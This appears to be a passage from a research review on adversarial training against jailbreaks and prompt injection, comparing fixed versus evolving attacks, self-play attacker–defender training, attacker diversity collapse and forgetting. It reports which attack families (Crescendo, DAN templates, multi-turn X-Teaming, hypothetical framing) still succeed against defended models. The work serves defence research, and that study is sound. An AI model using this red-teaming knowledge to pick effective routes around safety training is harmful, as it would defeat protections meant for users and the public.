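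R2D2 is a form of adversarial training designed to keep updating its attacks as the model changes. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) applied it to three vulnerable small models, and the average ASR fell from 58% to 10%. Attacks similar to the one used in training, such as suffixes and long templates, almost stopped working. But PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time, and Crescendo, which builds up to a harmful request over several turns, worked nearly as often as before. Updating attacks within one family during training apparently isn't enough to protect a model against a very different family.

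Another option is to keep the attacks fixed and renew the model's replies. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, paired 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions of them. At each step, the model being trained answers the jailbroken version, and a frozen copy that sees the plain request scores the answer. For each token $y_t$, training reduces

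$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy, $\tilde{x}$ is the jailbroken request and $x$ is the plain one. The model thus learns to respond as if the jailbreak weren't there, and it gets its corrections on replies that it currently gives. JPU does the reverse, with changing prompts and a fixed refusal as the target.

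Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. Their method resisted this attacker nearly 99% of the time on 100 new requests. For a version trained on fixed replies, the paper's abstract gives 87% as the rate of resistance, but its introduction gives 87% as the attacker's success rate. Renewed replies did better in either case, so some of the benefit of training on current data may not require new attacks. However, the learned attacker rewrites requests much as the training jailbreaks did, so this isn't strong evidence about unfamiliar attack families.

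*DARWIN* (2026) has the most carefully matched comparison of fixed and renewed attacks. It trains a guard, a separate model that screens for unsafe content, alongside an evolving attacker. A guard trained on a fixed dataset from the final attacker, with 200 strategies, caught 89.6% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks. When the same attacker generated new prompts during training, the guard caught 92.5%. When the strategies also evolved in response to the guard, it caught 95.0%. The versions had matching budgets and sample sizes, so more data can't explain the first gain, though it could explain the gain in JPU.

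*DARWIN* also tested attack families that were absent from training. They succeeded 49% of the time against a guard trained with a fixed pool of 50 strategies and 26% of the time against the full system. The full system had reached 200 strategies by then, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of renewing the attacks from the effect of greater variety. A better comparison is with a version that kept acquiring strategies but didn't take the current guard's performance into account. The attacks succeeded 38% of the time against that version, 12 points more than against the full system, which is good evidence that aiming at current weaknesses can help against unfamiliar attacks. This result applies to a guard and not to the chat model itself, and the share of unsafe content caught doesn't measure how many harmless prompts the guard would block.

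## Can adversarial training data be kept up to date as attacks change?

Defenders can renew adversarial training data quickly enough to block variants of attacks already seen. Keeping the data varied is harder, because an attacker trained to succeed tends to repeat whatever works. JPU renews its buffer of jailbreaks only within a single training run, but a deployed model faces new attacks for as long as people use it. Proposals for renewing the data over longer periods take attacks from either observed misuse or a trained attacker, and use them to update either the model or a filter in front of it.

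### Updating a filter from a few observed attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes watching for new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly, because no known defence stops them all. Once monitoring catches a successful jailbreak, a language model writes many prompts in the same style about other harmful topics. The developer then uses these variants and some harmless queries to retrain a guard that screens incoming prompts, and leaves the chat model unchanged.

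The benchmark covers six attack strategies, including PAIR, ReNeLLM, Crescendo and ciphers. Each strategy also has a variant that the guard is not trained on, such as a different cipher. The example attacks and the two test sets all use different harmful questions. The protected models are GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

Given one example of each strategy, the best guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on those strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants. These are relative reductions, so a 50% success rate would fall to 0.2% on the strategies in the examples and to 3.2% on the unseen variants.

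Most of the benefit depended on generating variants. The average ASR over both test sets was about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts at variants per strategy and about 12% with none. Peng and colleagues repeated the observed jailbreaks in the training set without variants to make it the same size, so the improvement came from variety rather than extra training.

Peng and colleagues report a minimal increase in refusals of harmless queries on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT queries, after setting the guard's threshold to keep its original refusal rate on the training data. This was a fairly easy test, because the guard had trained on harmless queries from the same collection, which its creators had filtered for inappropriate content. Borderline requests like those in XSTest would be a harder test.

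The 93.6% figure also doesn't show how well rapid response handles a new family of attacks, because the experiment never left a whole family out of training. A new cipher, for example, belongs to the same family as earlier ciphers. Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the first successful attacks, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could do great damage. It can't protect a model whose weights are public, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the guard.

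### An attacker that invents strategies

A developer can also try to find new attacks before users do. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, train an attacker and a defender in alternation:

1. GPT-4o reads ten research papers on jailbreaks and extracts their strategies.
2. The attacker, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, uses these strategies to write jailbreaks for about 4,000 harmful requests.
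3. The attacker analyses its failures and proposes revised or new strategies. It then trains on the attempts that two safety judges marked as successful.
4. The defender trains to refuse the successful jailbreaks, with ordinary conversations mixed in to preserve its helpfulness.

The next round repeats steps 3 and 4 with the new attacker and defender. The first defender already had circuit breakers, a method that some researchers class as unlearning, before the refusal training began.

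Wang and colleagues tested each stage on 100 new harmful requests. The attacker made eight attempts at each request, which counted as a success if any attempt worked. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Round | Before the attacker trains | After the attacker trains | After the defender trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 9% | 7% |

The first round of refusal training almost stopped this attacker. The second made little difference, lowering its success rate from 9% to 7%, or by two requests out of 100. As the attacker adapted, fictional scenarios and role-play fell from about a quarter of its successful strategies to less than 5%, while neutral technical language and indirect questions became more common. Although the method is called "lifelong", the experiment ended after two rounds.

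Wang and colleagues also tried five attacks that were not in the ten papers. The original defender already resisted four of them almost completely, so only the fifth, Simple Adaptive Attack, left much room for improvement. Its success rate fell from 100% to 96% after the first round and to 38% after the second.

Even this result is hard to interpret, because the 100% attack success rate came from a judge that applies fixed rules. A language-model judge found that the original defender had resisted most of the same attacks. As with MIX-JAIL, the rules may have counted nonsense replies as successes, so some of the improvement may come from the defender learning to refuse in words that match the rules.

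### Training the attacker and defender together

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, continuously update the attacks. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten version as the defender. Half the original requests are harmless. The attacker earns reward for drawing out a harmful answer or for getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

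The basic game is

$$\min_{a}\,\max_{d}\ V(a, d)$$

where $a$ and $d$ are the attacker's and defender's strategies and $V$ is the defender's average reward. The reward is negative for an unsafe reply and zero for a plain refusal. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would answer every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The defender can always refuse and score zero, so its equilibrium score can't be negative. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the score below zero.

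The proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach such a point, and "safe" here means whatever the reward model scores as safe, so the experiments are more informative. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks for Qwen2.5-14B, and also trained both versions on ordinary conversations. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
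|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, ASR | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| WildGuardTest, ASR | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| HarmBench jailbreaks, ASR | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN role-play templates, ASR | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Self-play did better on three of the four jailbreak tests and no better on DAN. The large gain on WildJailbreak is the one most closely tied to the training data, because the requests that started each self-play game came from the same dataset.

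Liu and colleagues also ran attacks that adapt to the target. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% on the original model to 10.8% after self-play, but X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Liu and colleagues give no matching figures for the model trained on fixed attacks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from renewing the attacks.

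In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) use separate attacker and defender models and alternate between updating each one every ten steps. Their method, AdvGRPO, trains the attacker in advance so that the defender has difficult attacks to learn from. Training against a stronger attacker made the defender safer. On HarmBench, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.8% to 8.1% with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and to 4.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. But DAN templates still worked 24.0% of the time after training with the larger attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker had settled on too few approaches.

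### Why trained attackers narrow

AdvGRPO trains its attacker with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request, and training makes the attacks that score above the group's average more likely. If the score depends only on success, a copy of a working attack scores as high as a new attack that works.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how far this goes. The measure, Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), compares the spread of the trained attacker's prompts with that of the untrained attacker's:

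$$\text{ADR}_u = \frac{d_{1,u} + d_{2,u} + \dots + d_{n,u}}{d_{1,0} + d_{2,0} + \dots + d_{n,0}}$$

For each harmful request, the attacker writes eight prompts. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, and $d_{i,u}$ is the average distance between pairs of these vectors for request $i$ after $u$ attacker updates. The sums cover the $n$ requests with enough valid prompts to compare. If two requests have average distances of 0.20 and 0.30 before training and 0.10 and 0.20 afterwards, ADR is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6, which means the prompts are 60% as spread out as they were before training.

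The experiment trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker against Phi-4-mini, a small open model, in three runs, each with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. In the final checks, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. During training, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

In two runs, diversity rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before falling, so a shorter experiment could have found an increase. Attacks also grew longer during training, which affects the distances. Comparing only attacks of similar length gave ADRs of 0.68 to 0.72, a smaller decline. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the reported confidence intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

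The attacks also shifted towards hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment. This technique grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. In one run, however, successful attacks remained spread over several techniques while ADR fell just as far. Attacks can therefore become more alike within each technique, which counting techniques would not reveal.

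The defender didn't keep up, even though the attacks were becoming more alike. Across the runs, the attacks' median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first three updates to about 40% in the last three. Each defender update had only about 12 optimisation steps, and a developer might train the defender for longer. The experiment also didn't test the defender on other attack families, so it shows that the attacks became less varied but not how much protection the defender lost as a result.

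A companion study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested whether a changing defender prevents the narrowing. The table compares three versions of the experiment.

| Version | ADR after 12 attacker updates | ADR after 24 | First update with ADR below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender updated | 0.89 | 0.55 | 16 |
| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 | 10 |
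| Defender updated, attacker's learning rate halved | 1.00 | 0.71 | 19 |

Updating the defender seemed to delay the narrowing by about six updates but didn't prevent it. The delay is uncertain because each version ran only once. The first two versions had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 by then.

The success-only reward is the most likely cause. In all 72 attacker updates from the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more similar to one another than attacks overall were. In the new runs, attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, even against a frozen defender. Rewarding only success would therefore keep training the attacker to repeat what had already worked. Tava did not change the reward to test this directly.

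Liu and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about self-play. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, one tactic made up 86.3% of its attacks, but with self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. Timing might explain part of the disagreement, since Tava's updated defender also looked far better than the frozen one after 12 updates. The attackers' incentives also differed, because Liu's self-play attacker had to get harmless requests refused as well, and it earned extra reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless requests harmless when it rewrote them. Neither study isolates the effect of these differences.

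### Rewarding strategies that are new

The obvious remedy is to reward variety, but the choice of measure matters because an attacker can reword the same trick indefinitely. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a bonus for less predictable word choice, which improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune. Another technique kept word choice varied, but the attacker's dominant strategy stayed the same.

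*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards new strategies instead. It studies prompt injection, where an agent has to ignore the injected instruction and still finish the user's task. A chat model can simply refuse a jailbreak, so the results may not apply directly to jailbreaks.

Their method asks a language model to describe how each successful attack redirects the agent. It condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of basic strategies. Another model then grades how fully the dictionary explains each new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\text{ES}$ is this grade, and $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, the extra reward is

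$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,(1 - \text{ES})$$

A successful attack graded 0.9 receives a reward of 0.1, and one graded 0.2 receives 0.8. A failed attack receives no reward, so the attacker gains nothing by writing nonsense. The dictionary keeps its old entries as it grows, so the attacker can't collect the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy. This method directly targets attack techniques, whereas RACC's directions mostly represent kinds of harm.

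He and colleagues compared their attacker with two others, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They trained Qwen3-4B on the attacks each attacker found, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of good behaviour. The last two columns give the highest ASR among three attacks not used in training.

| Source of training attacks | Training tasks on which an attack succeeded | Attacks collected | Worst ASR after reinforcement learning | Worst ASR after imitation |
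|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |

PISmith's attacks succeeded on twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer's, but reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks produced a less robust agent. A developer who chose the attacker with the higher success rate would therefore have picked the worse source of training data. With imitation learning, PISmith's attacks produced the more robust agent, but by only one task out of 40. On Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith's attacks gave slightly worse protection than RL-Hammer's with both training methods.

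PIPETTE's attacks gave the best protection in all four comparisons. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, so the gain might not come entirely from variety. But quantity can't be the only factor, because with reinforcement learning, PISmith's larger collection did worse than RL-Hammer's.

The complete system, which adds its own way of training the defender, also resisted attackers that made up to 250 attempts per task to find a working injection. The stronger search succeeded on 70% of tasks against the original Qwen3.6-27B and 5% against the defended version. When there was no attack, the defended agent completed 92.8% of tasks, compared with 93.8% for the original. The searches adapted to the agent's responses, but their instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, so an attacker who targeted it might do better.

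PIPETTE shows how to make a batch of training data more varied. But it collects all its attacks against the original agent before training the defender, so it doesn't test what happens when a developer repeats the process on an agent that has already changed.

### Do later updates undo earlier protection?

Training a model to resist new attacks may make it less resistant to old ones. Developers can check for this by saving the attacks from every round of training and rerunning them after each update. Let $a_{s,t}$ be the success rate of attacks from round $s$ against the model after round $t$. If $a_{1,5}$ is much higher than $a_{1,1}$, the model has lost some of the protection it had after the first round.

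To avoid forgetting, Wang and colleagues retrained the original defender on the saved jailbreaks in each round instead of continuing from the latest version. Their results correspond to an $a_{1,1}$ of 4% and an $a_{2,2}$ of 7%, but they don't report $a_{1,2}$, which would show whether the second defender still resisted the first round's attacker. Results on published attacks are reassuring. A code-based attack that worked 68.5% of the time on the original defender worked 0% of the time after both rounds. But they ran only two rounds, and because they restarted each time, their results don't show how serious forgetting would be if training continued from the latest defender. Restarting also takes more computation as the collection of jailbreaks grows.

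Self-play and AdvGRPO keep updating the same defender, which makes forgetting more likely. Their main comparisons score only the finished defender on standard tests, so they can't show whether it gained protection and then lost it during training. A guard could also forget if it were trained on new strategies one after another, as they would arrive in practice, but Peng and colleagues trained theirs on all six strategies together.

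Comparing successive commercial models doesn't answer this question either. Fable 5.1 resisted persuasion attacks less well than Fable 5, but Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a different attacker model.

Tava checked whether over-refusal built up in each of the three original runs by testing after 4, 8 and 12 rounds. The defender never refused more than two extra prompts out of 56, and the number did not rise steadily. This evidence is limited because the prompts were ordinary instructions, and a model can answer all of them while refusing innocent requests that sound dangerous.

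In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made Qwen2.5-7B answer fewer harmless requests, especially on harder tests. On harmless WildJailbreak requests, which imitate the style of jailbreaks, it answered 99.2% before this training, 95.6% after training with the smaller attacker and 88.8% after training with the larger one, which gave more protection. On XSTest, the drop was at most two percentage points.

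Design choices can matter more than the number of updates. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender normally reason privately before they write. Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.4% of harmless WildJailbreak requests before self-play, 93.6% after self-play with private reasoning, and only 52.8% after self-play without it.

Estimates for the same method also conflict. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B answered 96.0% of harmless XSTest requests after self-play, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give 82.8%, which they took from the developers of a competing method. Different versions of the method or the test might explain the gap.

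Wang and colleagues put XSTest into their training data to prevent over-refusal, so it could no longer serve as an independent test. The average score for general ability stayed at about 56%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 69.5% after the first round and 68.5% after the second, while one of the two coding scores rose. Most of the drop in mathematics came in the first round, which is mildly encouraging for a process meant to run many times.

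### Filters, refusals and unlearning

Before release, developers can retrain the model itself. He et al. describe pairing automated attacks with adversarial training before deployment as common industry practice. One example Tava cites is Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle for its Phi-3 models, which links the search for failures to safety post-training.

After release, a filter is easier to update than the model it protects, because it is usually much smaller and retraining it doesn't affect the model's other abilities. Peng and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, designed rapid response for use after release and suggest rewarding outsiders who report new jailbreaks. A developer could block a new attack within days by updating the filter, then add the attack to the next model's training data.

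None of these experiments repeats safety unlearning as new attacks arrive. Wang and colleagues started from a model with circuit breakers but added only refusal training in later rounds. Tava's experiments come closest because they repeatedly trained the defender with DPO, which can amount to unlearning if $\beta$ is small enough (they used 0.1).

The suppression here was probably much weaker than in unlearning. In the companion study, the training loss ended between 0.02 and 0.06. At this $\beta$, a loss of 0.04 means the refusal has become about $10^{14}$ times more likely relative to the harmful answer. Even if all of this came from the harmful answer becoming less likely, each token in a 300-token answer would be only about 10% less likely on average. Safe Unlearning, by contrast, raised the perplexity of harmful answers by a factor of several hundred thousand.

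Continual unlearning might need updating less often than continual refusal training. If new disguises no longer draw out an unlearned answer, the developer would mainly have to add new kinds of harmful answer to the forget set. PAIR's success against Safe Unlearning suggests that some new prompts would still draw out answers the forget set doesn't cover, and a trained attacker could help find them. In an experiment, researchers could collect those answers, unlearn them in successive rounds, and compare the result with refusal training on the same attacks. After each round, they would need to rerun the old attacks and measure over-refusal, since repeated unlearning could also erode harmless knowledge.
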